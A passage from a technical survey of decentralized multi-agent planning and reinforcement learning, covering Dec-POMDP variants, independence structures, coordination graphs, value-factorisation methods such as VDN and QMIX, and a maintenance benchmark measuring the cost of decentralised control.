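The hierarchy also simplifies the planner's choice at each step. Given one linear function that represents future value, the planner tries each action for each history of agent 1. For each pair of history and action, it picks agent 2's best action separately for each possible history of agent 2, which is valid because agent 2 knows agent 1's history and action. The planner continues up the hierarchy in the same way.

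After two sounds in Dec-Tiger, agent 1 has four possible histories and agent 2, which knows both agents' sounds, has 16. There are $3^4\times3^{16}\approx3.5$ billion pairs of decision rules, but the planner needs to examine only $4\times3\times4\times3=144$ combinations of histories and actions. Peralez and colleagues prove that this smaller search finds an optimal pair of rules and is exponentially faster. The number of histories still grows with the horizon.

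### Contact that comes and goes

In the models so far, the agents' actions do not affect the communication channel. But a robot can lose contact by driving behind a hill, so a longer route that keeps it in range may be worth taking. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, from March 2026, models the time until each agent's next contact as random, with probabilities that can depend on the state and the agents' actions. Agents in contact pool their whole histories on a shared "blackboard" and follow a joint policy based on it, while the others act on their own memories.

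This model, the SDec-POMDP, becomes a Dec-POMDP if the agents are never in contact and a POMDP with full sharing if they always are. The paper calls it equivalent to both, but a planner cannot replace an SDec-POMDP with the fully shared POMDP, because the agents could not carry out the resulting policy while out of contact.

The exact planner RS-SDA\* extends the small-step search of RS-MAA\*. Its partial policies specify local actions for agents out of contact and joint actions for agents in contact. The planner computes values for agents in contact by ordinary backward induction over joint beliefs. To estimate the future reward of a partial policy, it averages the values with and without contact, weighted by the probability of each. This estimate is admissible, so the resulting policy is optimal.

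| Problem and horizon | No contact | Contact at times | Constant contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Fire-fighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars rovers, contact at drilling sites, 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, contact at survey sites, 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

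The two rover problems differ only in where the rovers can talk. Drilling takes two rovers at once, so talking at a drilling site helps them coordinate when they need to, and it gives nearly all the benefit of constant contact. One rover can survey a site alone, and talking there adds nothing at this horizon. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must work together to collect a patient and deliver the patient to a hospital. They can talk only in some situations where one has arrived and the other is one square away, yet they reach 96% of the value of constant contact.

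Contact can also shorten the search. On Dec-Tiger at horizon 10, the search took 271 seconds without contact and less than one second with it. But contact at survey sites lengthened the search from 4 seconds to 143.

The Dec-Tiger figures call for some caution because the paper's appendix may not match the experiment. It lists the accuracy of hearing as 0.75, but the values without contact match the standard benchmark, which uses 0.85. The appendix also lists a 75% chance that the agents share their histories when both listen. If those histories include the latest sounds, a simple plan earns about 46.7 over ten steps, more than the reported optimum of 34.72. In this plan, the agents open the safer door whenever they make contact and their latest sounds agree, and otherwise listen again. The experiment therefore probably used a different chance of contact or a different timing.

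### Sharing that makes approximation efficient

Partial sharing can also make planning easier. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023), Liu and Zhang give algorithms that, under two main assumptions, run in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

Under one condition, the belief that follows from the agents' common information must not depend on which policies they used earlier. Sharing everything with a one-step delay satisfies this condition, because the agents then know all the past actions and observations that affect the belief.

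The other assumption, *observability*, is that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different probabilities for the next observations. When an agent listens in Dec-Tiger, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85 that the tiger is on the left give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.745 for a sound from the left. Each new observation tends to correct errors in an old belief, so the planner can discard all but a short window of recent common information. The window's length grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the accuracy required, which keeps the number of possible windows quasi-polynomial. Dec-Tiger as a whole fails the condition, since the sounds after a door opens have the same probabilities wherever the tiger is.

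The main guarantee is for approximate equilibria, which may be far from a team's best joint policy. Liu and Zhang need further assumptions about the model to find that policy. The time and data their algorithms need can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. Liu and Zhang leave open how to avoid that growth and which combinations of sharing and observability would allow fully polynomial algorithms.

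## Problems whose structure makes planning easier

The hardness proofs for Dec-POMDPs use agents whose information and actions are tightly linked, but many real problems have weaker links. For instance, two robots may work in different places, or a machine may affect only its neighbors. A planner can exploit these weaker links, but each method requires an exact condition that ordinary features of a problem can violate.

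### Agents linked only by the reward

Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams such as Mars rovers that explore separate areas and cannot talk to each other while they work. The model is a Dec-MDP whose state consists of one local state per agent, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$. It has *independent transitions*, meaning that no agent can affect another's local state:

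$$T(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\prod_{i}T_i(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

It also has *independent observations*, meaning that each agent's observation depends only on its own local state and action. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* proves that in a Dec-MDP these two conditions together let each agent know its local state exactly. A rover's local state might be its position, the time left and the data it has collected.

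The rovers still have to coordinate, because two experiments at the same site may be redundant or may be worth more together. The value of a joint policy is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i V_i(\pi_i)+\sum_k c_k\prod_{i\in G_k}\Pr(E^i_k\mid\pi_i)$$

Here $V_i$ is what agent $i$ earns from its own work. The team also receives $c_k$, which may be negative, if every agent in the group $G_k$ completes its part $E^i_k$ of task $k$. The probabilities multiply because the agents' local processes are independent.

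Agents in this model don't need to remember their histories. A rover learns nothing about its partner from what it sees, so its belief about the partner depends only on the time and the partner's policy. A local policy can therefore map local states and times to actions. In tests by Becker and colleagues, each rover had 50 local states and a choice between collecting data and moving on, so a policy was one of about $10^{15}$ possible lists of 50 choices. Planning is NP-complete because a computer can check such short policies quickly, but the model still includes the hard one-step team problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis.

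### The coverage-set algorithm

Suppose two identical rovers share one site, and the team earns an extra 10 if both collect data there. Let $x$ be the probability that rover 2 does so. Rover 1 has many policies, but suppose that only these three are ever best:

| Rover 1's policy | Value of its own work | Probability of collecting at the shared site | Value including the shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
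| Stay away | 6 | 0 | $6$ |
| Go if time allows | 5 | 0.5 | $5+5x$ |
| Go straight there | 2 | 1 | $2+10x$ |

For any given $x$, rover 1 faces an ordinary MDP in which collecting at the shared site earns an extra $10x$. The coverage-set algorithm of Becker and colleagues uses this to find the three policies without listing all the others:

1. Solve the MDP at $x=0$ and $x=1$. The solutions are "stay away" and "go straight there".
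2. Find where their two lines cross, which is at $x=0.4$, and solve the MDP there. Both known policies are worth 6 at that point, but "go if time allows" is worth 7, so add it to the set.
3. The new line crosses the others at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.6$. Solving the MDP at these points finds nothing better, so the set is complete.
4. For each policy in the set, compute rover 2's best reply, and keep the best pair.

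The values are linear in $x$, so a policy that is optimal at both ends of an interval is also optimal everywhere in between. The search can therefore stop after step 3.

In the example, whichever of the three policies rover 1 follows, rover 2's best reply is to follow the same one. The resulting pairs are worth 12, 12.5 and 14. All three are person-by-person optimal, so improving one rover's policy at a time could stop at the pair worth 12. The coverage-set algorithm compares all three pairs and chooses the one worth 14.

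With two shared rewards, the lines become planes over a square. Each further shared reward adds a dimension, and the number of crossing points grows exponentially with each one added. Becker and colleagues generated 200 random problems and skipped any whose coverage set had more than 600 policies. They solved all the problems with two shared sites, 79% with three and 76% with four. The slowest took about four hours.

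The algorithm spent most of that time proving that the set was complete. It found the optimal joint policy within the first 1,000 crossing points in 88% of the four-site problems, but a full run examined 18 million points on average. The algorithm gave no indication of how good its best policy was until it finished.

Petrik and Zilberstein removed this drawback in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014, first published in 2009). They represent each agent's policy by the probability that it visits each local state and takes each action there. The shared reward multiplies one agent's probabilities by the other's, so if either agent's policy is fixed, finding the other's is a linear program. Their algorithm bounds the remaining error as it runs and automatically removes dimensions that hardly affect the value. In the rover problem with five shared sites, this reduced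 the number of dimensions from 180 to five.

Petrik and Zilberstein's method solved all 200 of their problems with four shared sites in less than a second on average. They describe this as about 10,000 times faster than the coverage-set algorithm, though they appear to be comparing their average with the older algorithm's slowest run, on a different machine. Their guarantee still requires a number of points exponential in the number of dimensions. The method is mainly for two agents, but it extends to larger teams if the agents form two groups and every shared reward links one agent from each group.

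Both algorithms work best when there are few shared rewards, but when two robots are trying to meet on a grid, the reward depends on both positions at every step. For such problems, Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, plan over a simpler kind of occupancy state, a probability distribution over states that leaves out the histories because the agents don't need them. On a three-by-three grid with five steps, their exact planner took 0.13 seconds, while a generic version of the bilinear method took 571 seconds. On an eight-by-eight grid, it found the optimal joint policy for 100 steps in 215 seconds. Each robot on that grid has $5^{64}$ decision rules per step, so the planner uses a constraint solver to avoid listing them.

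### How ordinary problems break independence

Two robots pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides violate transition independence, because each one's movement depends on what the other does. A rover violates observation independence if it switches on a lamp that changes what its partner can see. Leaving a visible mark on a rock also violates it, and gives the partner a reason to remember what it has seen. The model allows a rover's finished task to make its partner's next task more valuable, but not quicker.

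Random changes in shared surroundings can make agents' outcomes correlated, even if no agent affects those surroundings. Becker and colleagues allow for external features such as weather, but multiplying the agents' probabilities is valid only if these features are predictable, as a clock is. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and two rovers collect data at a shared site on every sunny day and no others. The probability that both collect data on a given day is 0.5, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.25. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* avoids the problem by excluding external features that change at random.

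### From NEXP down to P

The same paper classifies problems by independence and by whether the agents have a goal. In a *goal-oriented* problem, every action has a cost, and the team receives a reward if it is in a goal state at the deadline. The costs are *uniform* if all actions cost the same, except waiting at the goal, which costs nothing.

| Problem, with a finite horizon | What an optimal local policy uses | Complexity |
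|---|---|---|
| General Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | The whole local history | NEXP-complete |
| Goal-oriented Dec-MDP without independence | The whole local history | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | Local state and time | NP-complete |
| The same, with messages that have a cost | Local state, time and the last state shared | NP-complete |
| Independent, goal-oriented, uniform costs, one goal | Local state and time | P-complete |
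| The same with several goals, if switching goals never pays | Local state and time | P-complete |

Independence between the agents reduces complexity the most, from NEXP to NP. Having a goal lowers it only when the agents are also independent. The paper left open whether independence lowers the complexity of a Dec-POMDP whose agents cannot jointly determine the state.

With a single goal, each agent solves its own MDP to reach its part of the goal in as few steps as possible. With several goals, the planner repeats this for each goal and chooses the one with the highest value. Planning for several goals this way requires that no agent ever gains by switching to another goal. This condition fails if, for example, a failed move leaves a robot much closer to a different meeting place that its partner might also reach.

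The argument for a single goal also requires a long enough deadline. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the deadline is five steps away. A road takes three steps, while a shortcut takes one step with probability 0.9 and eleven otherwise. The shortcut is faster on average, at two steps. But if the partner is certain to arrive and the goal is worth 20, the road's value is $20-3=17$ and the shortcut's is $0.9\times20-1.4=16.6$. If the partner arrives only half the time, the values are 7 and 7.6, so the shortcut is better. The best route then depends on the partner's policy, so the agents can no longer plan separately.

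### Adding up local values

Factored MDPs have a different kind of structure. The agents may affect one another's states, but each variable in the state depends directly on only a few others. For such an MDP, Guestrin, Koller and Parr's approximate value function has the form

$$V(s)\approx\sum_j w_j\,h_j(s)$$

in which each function $h_j$ depends on a few state variables. If the rewards are local too, the value of a joint action is also a sum of local terms, $Q(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_j Q_j(s,\mathbf a)$, each of which involves only a few agents. A *coordination graph* has one node per agent and a link between any two agents that appear in the same term.

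Take a chain of four agents in some fixed state, each choosing action A or B. Neighbouring agents share a term with these values:

| Term | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$, agents 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| $Q_2$, agents 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| $Q_3$, agents 3 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Only $Q_3$ involves agent 4, so agent 4 can work out its best reply to each of agent 3's actions and report what each reply is worth. Agent 3 adds these numbers to $Q_2$ and does the same for agent 2, and so on up the chain:

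| Agent that is eliminated | If its neighbour chooses A | If its neighbour chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 4, replying to agent 3 | A, worth 2 | B, worth 5 |
| Agent 3, replying to agent 2 | B, worth $3+5=8$ | A, worth $7+2=9$ |
| Agent 2, replying to agent 1 | A, worth $5+8=13$ | B, worth $3+9=12$ |

Agent 1 chooses A, for a total of 13. The other choices then follow in order along the chain, with agent 2 choosing A and agents 3 and 4 choosing B. This joint action is the best of the 16, even though it does not use the largest number in the tables, 7. The procedure evaluates four combinations for each of the three eliminated agents and two for agent 1, or 14 in all. That is little better than checking all 16 joint actions, but a chain of 30 agents requires only 118 combinations, compared with about a billion joint actions.

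The agents need less information than in a general MMDP, but they must communicate. Each must observe the state variables in its own local term. At every step, before anyone acts, agents 4, 3 and 2 each send two numbers up the chain, and the chosen actions are sent back down. If these messages are slow or costly, the method does not apply as it stands. The agents do not need a separate tie-breaking convention, since the messages determine a single joint action.

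The amount of computation elimination requires depends on the shape of the graph. In a ring, eliminating an agent creates a new term that links its two neighbours, so the planner has to consider pairs of their actions. In general, computation grows exponentially with the graph's *induced width*, the largest number of remaining agents linked to any agent when it is eliminated. A star is easy if the planner eliminates the outer agents first. But if the reward depends on how many agents use a shared channel, and no simpler form of that reward exists, every agent is linked to every other and elimination saves no computation.

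The planner computes the weights $w_j$ in advance with a linear program. In its direct form, the program has one constraint for every combination of state and joint action. All the constraints hold if the tightest one holds, and finding that one means maximising a sum of local terms. The planner can therefore use elimination again to replace these constraints with a much smaller set.

Guestrin, Koller and Parr tested this on computer networks in which each agent decides whether to reboot its machine. Rebooting loses any running job, but a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. A network of 30 machines has more than $10^{28}$ states. For a fixed type of network and fixed functions $h_j$, running time grew linearly with the number of machines. The policies came close to a loose upper bound and scored higher than two methods in which agents learn from shared rewards or values.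 In a star-shaped network, the agents rebooted the central server as soon as it became faulty, but let the outer machines finish their jobs first.

The approximation has no general quality guarantee. Even if every reward is local, the true value function may not be a sum of local terms, because a failure can spread from neighbour to neighbour over time. Functions of pairs of machines gave better policies than functions of single machines, but on one network, a ring of rings, they made the induced width too large. Learning methods also use sums of local values when no model is available.

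### Networks of agents

The networked distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP) has independent transitions and observations. Its reward is a sum of terms for small groups of agents linked in a coordination graph, such as neighbouring sensors that must point at the same target. According to Dibangoye and colleagues, it differs from the independent Dec-MDP in that the agents' combined observations need not reveal the state, but the reward must divide into local terms.

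If each reward term involves two neighbours, the value of a joint policy is a sum with one part per link, and each part depends on only two local policies. The planner can then eliminate agents as in the chain above, using whole local policies in place of actions. For five sensors in a chain, each with three actions and two observations as in Dec-Tiger, elimination over three steps needs about 19 million evaluations of pairs of local policies, compared with $5\times10^{16}$ joint policies.

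This removes the exponential growth in the number of agents, but not the growth with the horizon. With a horizon of four steps, a single link already has $2\times10^{14}$ pairs. Dibangoye and colleagues expect the exact ND-POMDP algorithm, GOA, to do better than general planners when most interactions involve two agents, but see no reason to expect an advantage when all the agents interact. The model does not apply if a sensor's signal jams its neighbour's readings, because the observations are no longer independent.

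In other networks, agents do affect their neighbours' states, but their influence takes time to travel. Suppose each agent follows a fixed policy based on its local state, and its next state depends only on its own and its neighbours' present states. A change more than $\kappa$ links away cannot affect an agent's reward for the first $\kappa$ steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything beyond that distance changes the agent's expected discounted total by at most

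$$\frac{\gamma^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, keeping this below 0.1 requires information from up to 43 links away, which is too far to be called local. The bound improves if influence also weakens as it spreads. Let the influence of one agent on another be the largest change that the first agent's state can make to the probabilities of the second's next state. If the influences on each agent, including that of its own current state, sum to at most $\rho<1$, then $\gamma\rho$ replaces $\gamma$ in the bound. With $\rho=0.5$ and the same $\gamma$, three links are enough.

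These bounds help a planner evaluate a joint policy from local information, but they do not identify the best one. The stronger bound also excludes many ordinary systems. If a broken machine stays broken until someone repairs it, then without a repair its current state has an influence of 1 on its next state. A power failure that shuts down a whole network at once affects distant parts as much as nearby ones.

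### Deterministic dynamics

The agents may also be uncertain only about the starting state. A delivery robot might not know which roads are blocked, but blocked roads stay blocked, the robot's moves always work, and it always sees a blockage when it reaches one. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) calls this model a Det-Dec-POMDP. Every transition and observation probability is 0 or 1, and only the starting state is random.

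Under a fixed deterministic joint policy, each starting state leads to exactly one sequence of events, so with $N$ possible starting states, at most $N$ joint histories can occur at any step. A joint policy needs actions only for those histories, so a computer can check it quickly. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, this puts the planning problem in NP. The problem is still NP-hard, because the starting state can contain the private observations of the one-step team problem. Exact search remains difficult in practice because different policies lead to different histories and there are a great many policies to consider.

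The paper's solver, Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP), is a version of JESP, which improves one agent's policy at a time. If the other agents follow deterministic finite-state controllers, the remaining agent faces a deterministic POMDP. Observations can only rule out possibilities, so the number of states the agent considers possible never grows. IDPP passes this problem to a specialised single-agent solver, updates the agent's controller and moves on to the next agent. It finds starting policies by having each agent plan as if the others could see the state.

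The tests used two kinds of problem. In one, robots on a road map try to reach their own destinations, each worth 500, and can learn about blocked roads by watching one another move. In the other, they collect boxes from unknown positions. The table compares IDPP with two earlier versions of JESP for policies without a fixed horizon. It gives average discounted returns and running times in seconds.

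| Problem | States | Starting states | IDPP | MCJESP | InfJESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 map, 5 uncertain roads | 2,600 | 32 | 912.7 (2 s) | 874.4 (159 s) | 918.4 (24 s) |
| 4×4 map, 12 uncertain roads | 1.05 million | 4,096 | 798.5 (571 s) | 459.6 (1,381 s) | Failed |
| 5×5 map, 14 uncertain roads | Over 10 million | 16,384 | 873.2 (1,707 s) | 531.1 (4,116 s) | Failed |
| 5×5 grid, 4 boxes | 2.8 million | 2,730 | 315.6 (4,662 s) | 237.1 (8,510 s) | Failed |

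The exact planner MAA\* ran out of memory on the smallest map at horizon 10. IDPP's starting policies scored 516.8 on the largest map, so most of its lead over MCJESP there came from the later rounds of improvement.

Like JESP, IDPP guarantees only person-by-person optimality. InfJESP's higher score on the smallest map shows that IDPP missed the optimum there. Without upper bounds for the larger problems, it is unknown how far its other scores are below the optimum. Every test had two agents, so it is also unknown how well the method handles larger teams. A slipping wheel, an unreliable sensor, or a road that reopens at random while the robots are driving would violate the model.

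## Learning when the model is unknown

The planners described so far all require known transition, observation and reward probabilities. Agents without that knowledge have to try actions, see what follows and adjust their policies, which is called reinforcement learning. A single agent that sees the state can learn an optimal policy with a simple method called Q-learning. The proof that it can do so no longer holds when another agent is learning at the same time.

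### A target that moves

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. When action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. On average, this target equals what a sweep of value iteration would compute, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the random errors average out and the estimates converge to the true values. The convergence proof requires all samples to come from the same transition probabilities and rewards.

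Suppose agent 1 treats agent 2 as part of its environment. After $k$ updates, agent 1 faces the transition probabilities

$$T_1^{(k)}(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2^{(k)}(a_2\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

The transition function $T$ stays the same, but agent 2's policy $\pi_2^{(k)}$ changes as agent 2 learns. The values agent 1 is trying to estimate therefore change too, a problem known as *non-stationarity*.

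The left-right game shows the effect. Two agents earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each agent picks the side with the higher estimate and sets $\alpha=0.5$. There is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

| Round | Agent 1's estimates (left, right) | Agent 2's estimates (left, right) | Choices | Reward | Agent 1's true values (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
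| 1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 | Left, right | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | Right, left | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.3 | Left, right | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.15 | Right, left | 0 | 1, 0 |

After round 1, agent 1 correctly lowers its estimate for going left, but agent 2 switches sides at the same time, so left is now the better choice. This pattern repeats forever. All four estimates shrink towards 0, although in every round one of agent 1's actions would have earned 1.

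Occasional random choices solve the problem in this game. If agent 1 happens to go right in round 3, both agents' estimates for right rise above 0.6 and stay there. Old data can still mislead the agents. Many learning systems store and reuse past experience, and Garrido-Merchán points out that these records come from a joint policy that no longer exists.

### When exploring makes the best action look bad

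In other games, random choices steer the agents away from the best joint action. Claus and Boutilier introduced this one, the Climb Game, in 1998:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While both agents choose at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. Agent 2 also does best with C, so both settle on C and earn 5. Agent 2 then finds that B earns 6 when agent 1 plays C, and agent 1 finds that B earns 7 when agent 2 plays B. They both stay with B because an agent that tries A alone gets −30.

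In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained nine methods on 25 rounds of this game, with 30 runs per method. The two methods that treat the team as a single agent choosing joint actions always reached the maximum total of 275. Most of the others typically ended at or below 175, which is 7 per round, and rarely or never reached 275.

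### Training together, acting apart

A team that learns in a simulator can use information that its members will not have during execution. Under *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the learning algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Each agent's policy takes only its own local history as input, so it still works without the extra information. The Dec-POMDP planners similarly compute all the local policies together before execution starts.

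Two families of methods from before 2025 use this arrangement and are still the usual baselines. One learns a value for joint actions that splits into a part for each agent. The other learns the agents' policies directly and uses the extra information to evaluate them.

### Splitting the value between agents

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, represent the value of a joint action as a sum:

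$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s local history and $\mathbf h$ is the list of all the agents' histories. Training adjusts all the $Q_i$ together so that their sum fits the Q-learning target for the team's reward. Each agent can then find its part of the best joint action by maximising its own $Q_i$, without knowing the others' histories. Researchers call this property *individual-global-max*.

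QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the $Q_i$ and can take the state into account. The network's weights on the $Q_i$ cannot be negative, so raising one agent's $Q_i$ never lowers $Q_{\text{tot}}$:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n;s),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\ge0$$

This *monotonic* mixture also has the individual-global-max property, and it can represent more value functions than a sum. Both methods give each agent a single ranking of its own actions that does not depend on the other agents' actions, whereas each term in a coordination graph may depend on several agents' actions.

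Bhustali and colleagues use a repair game to show why that is a problem. Two components have failed, and the system needs only one. Suppose the repairs cost 2 and 3, and leaving both components broken costs 20. The table shows each method's closest possible fit when all four joint actions count equally.

| Joint action | True reward | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotonic mixture (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
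| Neither repairs | −20 | −15 | −20 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | −2 | −7 | −3.3 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −3 | −8 | −3.3 |
| Both repair | −5 | 0 | −3.3 |

The sum is wrong by 5 in every row and ranks "both repair" first. The monotonic mixture fits better but also leads both agents to repair. It has to rank repairing above doing nothing for each agent to represent the benefit of one repair over none, so each agent repairs regardless of what its partner does. The team gets −5 when it could have had −2. More data would not help, because no parameter setting in either method matches the true rewards.

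The damage also depends on how often each joint action appears in the data. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training as a fitting problem that weights each joint action's squared error by how often the current policy takes that action. If agent 1 repairs 95% of the time and agent 2 repairs 5% of the time, the best-fitting sum puts "only agent 1 repairs" at about −2.1 and "both repair" at about −4.1, so the agents keep the best joint action.

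If both agents usually repair, the data correctly show that either one could save money by stopping while the other continues. VDN adds the two savings and so values "neither repairs" at about −2, although its true reward is −20. Both agents then stop repairing at the same time. Bhustali and colleagues' proof that VDN always chooses "both repair" gives every joint action equal weight, so it does not cover agents that mostly take the actions they currently prefer.

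### Dropping the monotonicity rule

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, let the weights in QMIX's network be negative. They tested the change on a game where two agents earn 12 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Standard QMIX estimated the value of the best pair of actions at −12 and chose a pair that earns 0. The unrestricted version learned all nine payoffs correctly and chose the best pair, as long as the agents mostly took the actions they currently valued most.

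The unrestricted version also did better than standard QMIX and two more elaborate methods on three combat maps from the game StarCraft and three football tasks, though with only five runs per task. It used a different learning target and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the rule.

Hu and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. An unrestricted network can fit every payoff perfectly even when maximizing each agent's own $Q_i$ gives the wrong joint action, and they claim that training moves away from such points. The theorem cannot be correct as stated. The training loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative and equals zero at every perfect fit. Every perfect fit is therefore a minimum, where gradient descent has no downhill direction to follow. The experiments still show that monotonicity is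 unnecessary on these tasks, but the reason remains unexplained.

### Critics that see everything

Policy-gradient methods learn each agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i;\theta_i)$ directly by adjusting its parameters $\theta_i$. A separate estimator, the *critic*, predicts the team's future reward. After each joint action, the algorithm compares what happened with the prediction and makes the update

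$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\alpha\,\hat A\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i;\theta_i),\qquad \hat A=r+\gamma V(\mathbf h')-V(\mathbf h)$$

If the outcome is better than predicted, $\hat A$ is positive and the action becomes more likely. A *centralised* critic $V$ takes all the agents' histories or the true state as input. The agents need the critic only during training, so its inputs do not change what information they need to act later. The most widely used version, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), also limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. Independent PPO (IPPO) is the same method with a separate critic for each agent that sees only that agent's history.

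A centralised critic gives better predictions, but the agents still change their policies separately. Suppose both agents in the Climb Game choose B 95% of the time and A 5% of the time. When agent 1 tries A, it earns $0.05\times11-0.95\times30\approx-28$ on average, compared with about 5 for B. Even with a perfect critic, agent 1 will therefore learn to choose A less often. An algorithm that learns one probability for each joint action can make it more likely that both agents choose A without making it more likely that one chooses A while the other chooses B.

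Garrido-Merchán also points out that giving a critic the joint action as input only partly addresses non-stationarity. The critic no longer has to average over the other agents' actions, but their policies still change during training and stored experience still goes out of date.

### The price of decentralisation in maintenance

Bhustali and colleagues' main experiment, from March 2026, measures the loss on a maintenance problem small enough that a planner can compute a near-optimal central solution. Four components deteriorate independently from undamaged to damaged to failed. Each has its own agent, which can do nothing, inspect or repair. Inspections are sometimes wrong, so the agents act on beliefs about the components' condition. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections between 3 and 8, and a system failure costs 750.

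The system works as long as at least $k$ of its four components work. It is a *series* system when $k=4$, since all the components must work, and a *parallel* system when $k=1$, since one is enough. The *price of decentralisation* is the extra cost relative to the central solution, $(C_{\text{dec}}-C^*)/C^*$. The table gives it as a percentage for the best of ten training runs.

| Method | Who decides, and on what information | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
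|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Q-learning (DDQN) | One agent, all information | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Joint actor-critic (JAC) | One agent, all information | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DCMAC | Separate choices, all information | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| IACC | Local information, centralised critic | 6.3 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| MAPPO | Local information, centralised critic | 7.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
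| QMIX | Local information, monotonic mixture | 12.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| VDN | Local information, sum | 15.4 | 7.5 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| IAC | Local information, local critics | 14.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| IPPO | Local information, local critics | 8.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Tuned maintenance rule | Fixed schedule and thresholds | 39.2 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 22.1 |

The average loss for the seven methods in which agents choose separately rises from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one. In a series system, every component has to work, so each agent should keep its own in good repair, and a single ranking of its actions can express that. In a parallel system, a repair is wasted if another component will keep the system running. The central solution maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the other two fail.

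Missing information does not seem to be the main cause. DCMAC's agents see everyone's beliefs when they act, yet they lose 6.8% in the parallel system, slightly more than IACC's agents, which see only their own. Under IACC's best policy there, no agent inspects; two repair their components every five steps, at different times, and the others do nothing. Centralised critics give no consistent advantage either, since MAPPO does better than IPPO with $k=1$ but worse with $k=2$.

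The percentages exaggerate how fast the loss grows. The central solution costs about 748 in the series system but only 50 in the parallel one, so the same loss is a much larger percentage in the parallel system. In units of cost, the average loss rises from 2.0 for $k=4$ to 6.6 for $k=3$ and 7.8 for $k=2$, then falls to 5.2 for $k=1$. Redundancy still makes coordination harder than in the series system.

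The losses may also be larger than they look for two other reasons. The planner ran for 48 hours without proving its solution optimal, and its lower bound for the parallel system is 13% below the cost of that solution. Choosing the best of ten runs also hides failures. The median QMIX run in the parallel system lost about 20%, and two of the ten IAC runs ended with more than four times the central cost. The best runs all still beat the tuned maintenance rule by a wide margin.

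### Tests that need little memory

The agents in the maintenance problem receive ready-made beliefs, so they don't have to learn what to remember. Most Dec-POMDPs don't provide these beliefs, so researchers usually give the agents recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of memory improves performance on the common benchmarks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with and without recurrent networks, using ten runs for each.

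| Benchmark | Task | Scenarios where memory raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | Moving to landmarks, sometimes with messages | 3 of 3 |
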